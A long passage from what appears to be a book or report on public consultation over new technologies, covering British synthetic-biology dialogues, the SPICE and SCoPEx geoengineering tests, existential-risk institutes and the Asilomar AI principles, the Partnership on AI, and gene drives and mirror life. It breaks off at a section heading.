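The project cost £334,000, not counting staff time. Total British funding for synthetic biology from 2005 to 2010 was between £18 million and £33 million, so the dialogue cost the equivalent of 1 to 2 percent of that funding. In October 2010 the heads of the two research councils wrote jointly to participants to say what they would do. They also passed the public's worries about regulation to the government's chief scientific adviser. The BBSRC began to review how it dealt with ethics in grant applications, and the EPSRC drew on the dialogue in its existing work on "responsible innovation". The councils also proposed a study of what the public had said across several new technologies.

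Grant and Gardiner were careful not to overstate this. One official could not name any policy that had changed and suggested judging the exercise in 25 years. When interviewers rang six participants months later, all said they had learned something, but few could explain synthetic biology with confidence and some had misunderstood it. One had moved from fear of the apocalypse towards optimism, while another said the experience had hardened his opinions.

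Grant and Williams (2010) report in *Synthetic biology dialogue interim evaluation report* that overseeing the project was sometimes difficult. The outside oversight group needed more time to build trust, and better planning might have brought in more people from industry and campaign groups.

At a follow-up workshop in Bristol in February 2011, about 40 people working in the field discussed the results. Some scientists resented the suggestion that they had not considered the consequences of their work. Others warned that if funders pressed researchers about their purposes, applicants would exaggerate the benefits, which is a reasonable worry because promising a cure could help win a grant. Of the 24 who answered a survey afterwards, six expected the recommendations to affect them a lot and 14 a little.

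### SPICE and the stage gate

The EPSRC soon faced a harder test with climate engineering, which means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale to counteract global warming. One proposal is to imitate volcanoes by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Particles fall out of the air quickly, so someone would have to keep replacing them for decades. If the replacement stopped while carbon dioxide was still high, much of the postponed warming could arrive within a few years.

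Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was a £1.6 million British research project that began in 2010. Most of it was laboratory work and computer modelling, but its engineers also wanted to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up a hose. The water could not have affected the climate. The engineers hoped to learn how a tethered hose moves in the wind, in case someone later built one 20 kilometres high.

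The research councils made the balloon test depend on a stage gate. Companies use this method to manage new products: they divide a project into stages and release money for the next one only when a review panel is satisfied. The SPICE panel included engineers and natural scientists, a social scientist and a member of an environmental group. It met in June 2011 and applied five criteria:

1. **Safety.** The team had to identify the physical risks of the test and reduce them to an acceptable level. The panel was satisfied.
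2. **Regulation.** The test had to comply with the relevant rules, such as those on aviation. The panel was satisfied here too.
3. **Communication.** The team had to explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly enough for a balanced discussion. The panel wanted more work on this.
4. **Future uses.** The team had to describe what the technology might lead to, and have a way to revise that description as evidence arrived. The panel again wanted more work.
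5. **Public and stakeholder views.** The team needed a way to find out what people thought of those future uses. The panel wanted more contact with interested groups.

A conventional review would have stopped after the second criterion and approved the balloon flight. The other three required the team to consider the 20-kilometre version as well as the small one in Norfolk. But they required only that the researchers had looked into public opinion, so SPICE could have passed even if most people had opposed climate engineering.

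Nick Pidgeon and colleagues at Cardiff University had meanwhile held workshops in which about 30 members of the public discussed the project. Nearly all were willing to let the test go ahead as research, but very few were comfortable with putting particles into the stratosphere. In September 2011, however, the ETC Group and more than 50 other organisations called on the government to cancel the test, which they saw as a first step towards deployment. The councils postponed it so that the team could do the further work.

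In May 2012 the project's leader, the volcanologist Matthew Watson, announced that the team had cancelled the flight. He said there were no agreed rules for outdoor experiments of this kind. He also disclosed that two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on a similar delivery system before the project was funded, and that some of the team had not known. A patent meant someone might profit if climate engineering went ahead, and the public had heard nothing about the application.

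The panel therefore delayed the test but did not cancel it, and the laboratory and modelling work continued. None of the panel's five criteria covered who would own the invention, although participants in the synthetic biology dialogue had asked scientists a year earlier, "What are you going to gain from it?"

### SCoPEx and the Saami Council

Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a more ambitious plan. Frank Keutsch, David Keith and their colleagues proposed to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. In 2019, Harvard appointed an independent committee to review the plan and advise on public engagement.

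The team first intended to fly in the American southwest but then arranged a flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden for June 2021, which would have tested the equipment without releasing any dust. Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and part of Russia. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the advisory committee asking it to stop the flight. They argued that the technology could have catastrophic effects and would weaken the will to cut emissions. They also complained that the researchers had reached an agreement with the Swedish Space Corporation without talking to the Saami or the Swedish government, and that every member of the committee came from the United States.

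At the end of March the committee recommended that Harvard suspend the flight until the researchers had held a proper discussion in Sweden, and the space corporation withdrew. SCoPEx never flew, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing it. He said he wanted to turn to other research, so the Saami Council's letter stopped the 2021 flight but can only partly explain why the project ended.

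Supporters of the research had a serious argument, since the test would have released only two kilograms of dust, and without experiments governments may one day have to decide about climate engineering in ignorance, perhaps during an emergency. But the Saami Council objected to the purpose of the test, and the small amount of dust did not address that objection. If the researchers had gone to the council first, they might still have failed to persuade it, but they would have learned of its opposition before booking a launch site.

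Neither cancellation settled whether anyone should do such experiments. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without consulting the public, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. Consultation gives opponents a chance to stop an experiment, so careful researchers may be easier to block than those who consult no one.

### Whom a small panel speaks for

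In 2003 the United States Congress called for citizens' panels and consensus conferences on nanotechnology. The communication scholar Dietram Scheufele argued in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?* (2011) that such meetings could not do what their supporters hoped. Danish organisers favoured applicants who were interested in the subject, so their panels could not show how opinion was distributed in the country. Almost none of the wider public takes part, and Americans' knowledge of nanotechnology had hardly changed since 2004. Scheufele wanted the effort to go into lasting support for public debate through the media and ordinary conversation.

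He is right about the numbers. Gavelin and colleagues accepted that none of the British nanotechnology projects measured public opinion, and they recommended finding ways to involve more people. But they argued in the projects' defence that the discussions raised questions specialists had missed. A good example is the preference for technologies that leave patients in control, which the research council could use without knowing what percentage of the country agreed. Small panels are much less useful for preparing a whole society for a difficult choice.

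### Dialogue as a way to win acceptance

Some critics suspected that governments wanted dialogue to make new technologies acceptable, and governments' own statements provided evidence for this. The British government wrote that dialogue would be crucial in "securing a future for nanotechnologies", and Dutch ministers presented citizens' input in a 2006 policy paper as the way to gain "societal acceptance". A specialist who took part in the synthetic biology dialogue told its evaluators that much of its worth lay in "the political value of being able to say we did one".

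A public dialogue can be worthwhile even when its sponsor has mixed motives. One member of the public thought the synthetic biology workshops were meant to sell him the technology, but he respected them because they covered the risks and let everyone form an opinion. A fairer test than motive is whether the outcome could have gone against the sponsor. SPICE meets this test, since the councils postponed an experiment they were paying for. The French debate looks weaker because the state had already made its main commitments.

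### Nothing definite to judge

Other critics said that upstream dialogue comes too early. A social scientist interviewed by Grant and Gardiner said of the Collingridge dilemma that "if you get involved too early you don't know what you're talking about". Scientists at the Bristol workshop similarly complained that their daily work moved in small steps and that they could not tell which step would matter to society. Krabbenborg adds that people find it fairly easy to discuss whether a new material is poisonous, because there are earlier cases and agencies that test for it. They have much less to go on when the question is how a technology might change the way people treat one another.

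Organisers tried to give participants something more definite to discuss. One British project presented three contrasting scenarios for a future with nanotechnology, one promising national wealth, one utopian and one sceptical. The EPSRC presented its six medical uses. Such material makes discussion easier, but its writers decide which futures people consider, and a specialist can unintentionally leave out an unwelcome one.

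Nanotechnology was also further along in development than the organisers of its public dialogues supposed. Scheufele reports that by about 2010 American shops were selling more than 1,000 products made with it, while four in five Americans said they were not well informed about it. People can at least ask the five questions from the synthetic biology dialogue without knowing what the eventual product will be. One person at the Bristol workshop planned to use them to train researchers from any discipline.

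## Research institutes on existential risk and their audiences, 2003–2022

Public bodies paid for most of the British dialogues on nanotechnology and synthetic biology. The institutes that study existential risk have depended much more on wealthy donors, and at first they addressed academics, technology companies and officials rather than panels of citizens.

In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees brought the subject to general readers with *Our Final Century*. He estimated, from personal judgement rather than calculation, that civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. He worried especially about what a few malicious or careless people could do with engineered germs. Rees often tells audiences that he put a question mark after the title, but his British publisher removed it and his American publisher renamed the book *Our Final Hour*.

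### Who founded the institutes and who paid

*Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, lists seven institutes and research groups founded by 2016. Four of them did the most to introduce people outside the field to the subject of existential risk.

| Institute | Founders | Main funders | Audience and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2005–2024 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom | The author James Martin, Open Philanthropy, Elon Musk | Academics and officials; research papers, popular books, policy advice |
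| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, United States, 2011 | The risk analysts Seth Baum and Tony Barrett | Private donors | Officials and professionals; risk analysis, articles, meetings |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2012 | Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | Tallinn, the Templeton World Charity Foundation | Academics, companies and officials; workshops, lectures, reports |
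| Future of Life Institute, United States, 2014 | The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark | Musk, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin | AI researchers, then the wider public; conferences, open letters, grants, podcasts, films |

A few donors supported several institutes at once. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique from inside the field, Cremer and Kemp (2021) counted more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy to the Oxford institute alone. Open Philanthropy, set up by a co-founder of Facebook and his wife, had also given $196 million for work on risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk.

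The Oxford researchers reached the largest readership through books, especially Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. Newspapers often reported this as the chance of extinction, although his figure also covers collapses from which humanity would never recover. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020 and later declined to renew its remaining contracts. The institute closed in April 2024.

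Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued that many people will not make sacrifices for the distant future, so advocates should look for measures that also bring benefits soon. Better monitoring of ordinary flu, for example, would be useful every winter and would also help a country spot an engineered virus.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge mostly brought specialists together. Its own *About us* page reports more than thirty workshops and claims that those it co-organised at the Vatican contributed to the Pope's 2015 letter on climate change. The centre also tried less formal methods. One of its researchers, Shahar Avin, guided the making of an add-on for the computer game *Civilization V* in which players have to deal with advanced AI.

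### A closed meeting in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Many AI researchers then regarded talk of dangerous machines as science fiction, and the institute wanted them to discuss the risks with people who were worried. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the institute kept journalists out and banned sharing speakers' words without permission so that people could be frank. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the organisers did not announce the conference until it was over.

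Five of the eleven members of the scientific committee worked for Google, its subsidiary DeepMind or Microsoft. The 79 people named in the group photograph include Musk, Bostrom, DeepMind's three founders and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI later that year. A typical session had a few 20-minute talks, then a panel and general discussion. On each of the first two full days, the organisers left more than two hours free in the afternoon for small groups to talk on the beach. One session was about whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction. Another was about jobs, but the programme lists no speaker from a trade union.

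Shortly afterwards the institute published an open letter in which it asked for research on making AI reliable and beneficial and suggested a list of topics. The letter referred to avoiding "potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction, which made it easy for cautious scientists to sign, and thousands did. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. In July 2015 the institute awarded the first grants, about $7 million for 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications.

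Like the Pugwash meetings of the Cold War, the conference used privacy to encourage discussion between people who might have avoided one another in public. It clearly affected research, because the money funded work that the letter had just called respectable. But the public saw only the finished letter, whereas journalists had been allowed to listen even at the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

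### The Asilomar AI Principles

Two years later the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, to seek agreement on rules for the whole field. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, reported 150 participants. Musk, the Google executive Eric Schmidt and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were there, and the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

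The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the principles:

1. They collected opinions from existing reports on AI and reduced them to a list of principles.
2. They surveyed the participants before the conference and rewrote the list.
3. Small groups at Asilomar discussed each principle, proposed new ones and sometimes produced competing versions.
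4. All participants then said which versions they supported, and the organisers kept only those with at least 90 percent support.

If all 150 people answered the last survey, 16 of them could block a principle. The 23 that passed cover research, ethics and longer-term issues. They include statements that AI systems should act in line with human values and that countries should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. A threshold this high protects minorities but also favours wording that people can interpret differently. Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) called the result "Motherhood and Apple Pie" in *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*.

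Even some signatories had doubts about the principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that nobody should assume a limit to what AI will be able to do. But he thought it hinted at an immediate danger from superhuman machines, and that this would distract people from job losses and terrorism. The institute published his objection alongside the principles.

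According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), the organisers wanted principles that researchers, company leaders and lay people would all accept. Lay people did not help draft them, but they could watch recordings of the talks, comment online afterwards and add their names. The institute's *AI Principles* counts 1,200 researchers and 2,342 people from outside AI and robotics among the signatories.

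Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the process left the public as bystanders while people with a financial interest in AI set the terms of debate. They point out that prominent critics of existing AI systems, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, were absent. They also list the Distributed AI Research Institute as missing, which is unfair because it did not exist until 2021. Their comparison with the 1975 meeting is more convincing. Paul Berg, who led that meeting, warned in 2008 that scientists could regulate themselves only while most of them worked for public institutions, whereas the AI meeting included heads of companies.

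No one was ready to enforce the AI principles or check whether companies followed them, whereas in 1975 a federal agency had been ready to act as enforcer. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but its resolution imposed no duties.

The format was still in use in April 2026, when a conference at Asilomar on AI in nuclear and biological security brought together more than 100 experts, including some from civil society. According to *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), the conference secretariat adopted the principles based on the discussions.

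Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute let its critics speak on its podcast. In the 2017 episode *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*, Stilgoe said that decisions about technology were political and should be opened to democratic discussion. Maynard worried that spending millions on a hypothetical superintelligence could lead people to miss nearer dangers. Listeners could hear the disagreement at length, but the podcast gave them no say in what the institute did next.

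### Film robots in the newspapers

Newspapers found it easiest to explain the subject through films. CNET reported the cautious letter of 2015 as a pledge to protect mankind from machines, and picture editors often chose the metal skeleton from *The Terminator*. Tegmark complained on the institute's website about articles illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. He wrote that the worry was the machines' competence rather than malice, and gave the example of an engineer who doesn't hate ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

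Other specialists objected to the idea of a takeover. In The Observer's *Artificial intelligence can scientists stop negative outcomes* (2015), an AI expert at the University of Bath said it was wrong to think of AI as alien, because people make it and can regulate it. Three years later, the newspaper told readers to worry less about "the march of the robots" in the headline of a column that Malik (2018) republished as *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*.

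The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the Cambridge centre helped to launch in 2016 with £10 million, studied these stories. Stephen Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and found that 25 percent thought AI meant robots, while 42 percent could give a plausible definition. Many felt they had no influence over how AI developed. Members of the centre later supported Better Images of AI, a free picture library launched in 2021 to give editors alternatives to pictures of humanoid robots.

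Better pictures can correct misunderstandings about what AI is, but there is little evidence on whether these efforts changed the coverage. The institutes had also contributed to the problem. Musk, who compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could end the human race, advised both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. Their fame brought publicity that a computer scientist's careful letter would not have received alone.

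### *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a deliberately frightening fictional film of nearly eight minutes. It shows palm-sized drones that recognise a face and fire a small explosive charge into the skull. A salesman demonstrates one on stage, and unknown attackers then use swarms of them to kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to explain that the technologies already exist and to ask for a ban.

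Campaigners showed the film in Geneva, where governments were discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and it quickly gained more than two million views online. Unlike the film robots in the newspapers, its drones had no will of their own, and people chose their targets.

In *IEEE Spectrum*, Paul Scharre, a former soldier who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for such weapons, called the film propaganda. He accepted that someone could build a small killer drone, but argued that the plot also required governments to mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, have no effective defence against them, and let terrorists obtain them in huge numbers. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues replied in the same magazine that mass production was likely without a treaty and that nobody had a reliable defence against a swarm.

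Both sides were partly right. Small armed drones have since become common in war, though the massacres in the film have not happened. Scharre was right that the film presented a chain of assumptions as a single prediction, so viewers could not tell which steps were doubtful.

Its effect on opinion is unclear. In a survey experiment published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but that brief references to such films did not change most people's views. People who already disliked the weapons may have chosen different films. Diplomacy has been slow in any case. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials were still calling on governments to begin negotiating a treaty.

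### The Partnership on AI

A standing forum might do more than conferences and films to change how companies behave, because it lasts longer. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation to bring companies together with academics and civil society groups. Companies provided much of its money, but its board had equal numbers of members from inside and outside industry.

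Facial recognition was a hard test for the Partnership on AI because several members sold the technology, while some civil society members wanted governments to ban it. In February 2020 the Partnership published an explanation of how these systems work. Its *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) says the purpose was to give policymakers, journalists and the public a shared language. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* notes that the explanation took no position on whether anyone should use the systems.

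Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it gave two main reasons: it had seen no sign that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically, and members disagreed so deeply that the Partnership's publications were of no use to a group that wanted bans on some technologies. Access Now also wrote that it had learned from its peers there, so its complaint concerned the Partnership's influence more than the quality of the discussion.

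Events in June 2020 support its view. During the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would leave the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. All three were founding members of the Partnership. Years of criticism from researchers and campaigners, followed by mass protest, had apparently influenced them more than the Partnership had, though private conversations there may have helped.

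The Partnership could be blunter on other subjects. Its 2019 report on software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend listed ten requirements, largely unmet, that courts should consider before using such software. The Partnership's large technology members had much less to lose from that advice. A forum like this can produce shared definitions, but a member that wants a ban needs some way to act when a company disagrees.

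### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they published their critique in December 2021. They were not disputing that catastrophes deserve study. They objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the field's dominant way of thinking, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

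1. **The usual definition contains a moral view.** Bostrom defines existential risk by the loss of humanity's future potential, which includes reaching "technological maturity". On this view, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe.
2. **Few people hold that view.** It combines the ideas that technology should transform human beings, that a larger total of happiness is always better, and that effects on the distant future matter most. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broader family of theories to which the second idea belongs.
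3. **The definition affects the remedies.** If halting technology is itself a catastrophe, a ban looks worse than developing the technology carefully. Cremer and Kemp note that *The Precipice* calls AI the largest risk but recommends research on making it safe rather than delaying it.
4. **Remedies can be dangerous.** Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as protection against technologies that could destroy civilisation. A government could use such an argument to justify emergency powers and then keep them.
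5. **The people who bear a risk should help to choose the response.** They have a right to do so, and a varied group is likely to notice mistakes that a uniform one misses.

They concluded that the field should recruit people with different values, state its moral assumptions openly, submit its policy proposals to citizens' assemblies, and seek wider approval for them.

The value placed on reducing extinction risk depends on moral assumptions. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ people who could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Someone who counts all of them equally would value a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction at 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Someone who gives little weight to people who may never exist would reach a far smaller number from the same probabilities.

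### Replies

Cremer and Kemp answer two objections. The first is that scholars only explore ideas and do not make decisions. Cremer and Kemp reply that the field actively seeks influence, and point to advice reaching the British government and to mentions of existential risk by a UN secretary-general. The second is that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction or a nuclear winter, whatever their philosophy. Cremer and Kemp accept this, but say that agreement ends when people must choose between different good futures.

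Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley took that common ground much further in a later paper, arguing that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only the lives of present citizens. In a simplified example, cutting the chance of a disaster that would kill all 330 million Americans by a tenth of a percentage point saves 330,000 lives on average. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American agencies have used in judging safety rules, that is worth $3.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley also thought that advocates should ask governments only for policies that present citizens could accept. Their argument weakens the link between studying existential risk and holding unusual moral views, though it still depends on estimates of how much a policy reduces the risk.

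The techno-utopian approach is also simpler than the field it describes, which Cremer and Kemp partly admit by calling it an "ideal type". Ord has written at length about how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Baum had already looked for reasons to reduce existential risk that do not depend on the distant future. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so at least one prominent institute did not regard technical progress as unstoppable.

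Evidence about public values is mixed. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, the death of 80 percent of humanity, and the death of everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was worse than the step from zero to 80. That share rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they said that survivors would go on to build a very good future. As Cremer and Kemp supposed, most people did not start with the philosophers' view, but many moved towards it when they heard the reasoning. An assembly's answer could therefore depend heavily on how its organisers described the future.

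The claim that diverse groups judge better is weaker than the claim that people have a right to be heard. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse team of problem-solvers outperforms a team of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the result follows from its special assumptions and does not support broad conclusions about real groups. Citizens can say which risks they would accept and which freedoms they would give up, but they cannot easily check an estimate of how a virus spreads.

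Funding was another difficulty. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the field's supporters discuss their work, that she and Kemp had lost collaborators over the paper and that colleagues had worried about how funders would react. Many readers welcomed the criticism. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a fund that quickly became one of the field's largest donors. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

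## Gene drives and mirror life: biologists consult before acting, 2013–2026

Cremer and Kemp argued that the people who bear a risk should help choose the response. Biologists working on gene drives had to take that demand literally, because one laboratory could release an animal whose altered genes might reach every country where the species lives.

A parent that carries one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half its offspring. A gene drive is an engineered gene that more than half the offspring inherit, so it can spread even if it doesn't benefit the animal. In the best-known design, the drive cuts the matching stretch of DNA from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. The animal then has two copies and passes one to nearly all its young. If such a drive worked perfectly and did the animals no harm, it could go from 1 percent of a population's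 gene copies to 99 percent in nine generations, which takes mosquitoes less than a year. Real drives spread less effectively, partly because some animals become resistant.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became known in 2013 for using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to develop gene drives. Ornes (2026) recounts in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Esvelt almost immediately argued against using them for profit until there were proper safeguards. He doubted that anyone had the right to run an experiment in which a mistake could affect the whole world. He now works on drives that would spread only locally.

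Villagers can't opt out of a release of gene-drive mosquitoes the way a patient can refuse a drug, and neither can neighboring countries. In November 2018, 196 countries agreed on rules for gene drives at a United Nations conference. The rules call for the consent or involvement, where applicable, of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, but don't specify how far from the release site people count as affected.

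Public consent may also mean little if it is sought too late. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne argue in *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (2018) that the public should be involved before any risk assessment, when people can still ask whether the problem is real and whether something else would solve it. They cite the company Oxitec, which met immediate opposition when it proposed releasing genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys.

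### The Nantucket mice

Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks carry, is common on the Massachusetts islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, and many ticks pick it up from white-footed mice. In 2016 Esvelt proposed engineering mice that would inherit immunity and releasing them on the islands. He went to the residents before his group began the laboratory work and told them he would drop the project if they did not want it.

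The residents' views affected the design. They preferred mice altered only with mouse DNA, and the plan does not use a gene drive. The immunity would spread only by ordinary inheritance, so the team would have to release very large numbers of mice for it to become common. MIT Media Lab's *In an effort to curb Lyme disease, scientists hope to release thousands* mentions hundreds of thousands for Martha's Vineyard. But without a gene drive, the change is much less likely to spread beyond the islands.

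The team has kept returning to hold public meetings and brief local officials. In April 2026, Buchthal, Chory, Hill and colleagues reported in *Heritable immunization of mice against Lyme disease enables ecological disease prevention* that they had bred mice that make an antibody against the Lyme bacterium over several generations. These were house mice, the usual laboratory species, rather than the wild white-footed mice on the islands. A release would also need approval from regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration.

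Ten years after the proposal, the residents have not had to decide on a release, so nobody knows how the veto would work if they were closely divided. The islands were also an easy place to try it, because the sea limits where the mice can go and the people who would live with them already suffer from the disease. Residents can also approve a change that harms the local ecology. CBS News traces Nantucket's tick problem partly to 1926, when islanders voted to import two female deer to join a lone buck.

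### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium funded by the Gates Foundation, hopes to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. It began work in 2012 in Burkina Faso, where the disease kills nearly 30,000 people a year. The consortium planned to work in stages. It released sterile males in 2019, then males whose offspring are almost all male. Mosquitoes with a gene drive would come only later.

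Researchers asked individuals for consent to activities such as collecting mosquitoes in their homes. For a release, they asked the village to agree as a community, because no resident could opt out. They also needed the state's permission. Target Malaria (2025) lists approvals from the national biosafety agency, the environmental assessment agency and a health ethics committee for its second release.

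Moloo (2018) objected that the consent of "only a handful of local residents" was not enough for a technology with possibly far-reaching effects. This objection is strong against releasing a gene drive but weaker against the first release, because sterile males leave no descendants, although each stage was meant to prepare for the next. The villagers had less influence than the islanders in Massachusetts, because scientists had chosen the technique before approaching the villagers.

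On 11 August 2025 the team released about 16,000 of the second type of male near the village of Souroukoudingan, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). A week later the authorities ordered the team to stop, and police searched the research institute and sealed its laboratories. On 22 August the government ended the whole project. *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) adds that the authorities ordered all samples destroyed and that the released males were killed with insecticide.

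People disagree about why Burkina Faso stopped the campaign. A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes the decision as part of wider pressure on non-governmental organisations by the country's military rulers. T-invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) blames Russia. These explanations could all be partly true.

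Target Malaria says it had built trust with local communities over 13 years, but any such trust did not stop the government from ending the project six weeks after its own agencies had approved it. Neither the decision of an unelected government nor the agreement of a few villages shows what most Burkinabè thought of the project. The vector biologist Fredros Okumu told *Science* that the decision was "a real blow" to hopes for gene drives. The decision also disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda who were working on their own modified mosquitoes.

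### What mirror life is

Esvelt also helped start a warning about mirror organisms, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because all the parts would have to switch together.

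Chemists can already make some large mirror molecules, which are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. One drug for dialysis patients consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Unlike these molecules, a mirror bacterium could reproduce.

Immune defences depend heavily on molecular shape. The cells that first detect an invader have receptors that fit its molecules as a glove fits a hand, and they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Later defences could also fail, because the body has to cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces before it can make many kinds of antibody, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would find less food than ordinary bacteria do, but it could use nutrients that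 have no handedness.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues could not rule out that mirror organisms would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought nobody could build a mirror organism for at least a decade.

### From private doubts to a public warning

Chemists had briefly raised the danger of mirror organisms in 1992, after a team made the first mirror protein, but few biologists paid attention because a whole mirror organism seemed so remote. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass, a biologist who attended, told Ornes that nobody there was an immunologist or an infectious disease specialist. According to Ireland's *Danger in the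 mirror* (2026), the foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to build mirror cells.

Open Philanthropy, the donor that supported several existential risk institutes, had meanwhile been studying catastrophic biological risks. It began funding Esvelt's biosecurity research in 2019, and he became worried about mirror life. The biologists in Virginia did not know about this work.

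In February 2022 Esvelt described his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist. Esvelt hoped Relman would find a mistake, but he could not. Relman then asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none could reassure him. Others joined the discussion, including the chemist Jack Szostak and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who shared the 2019 grant.

By early 2024 they had made these conversations into a more formal test, asking specialists to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the steps that come before antibody production. The method was sensible, but the group chose whom to ask, and specialists who found the idea silly may have been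 less willing to spend months on it.

Later in 2024 members of the group briefed the White House, American research agencies, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments. On 12 December the 38 authors published their article in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Most said they had been sceptical at first.

They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted funders to refuse to support such work and governments to control a few components that would bring researchers close to making a mirror organism. They proposed no new limits on making mirror molecules for drugs and other research.

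### Meetings, funders and a federal ban

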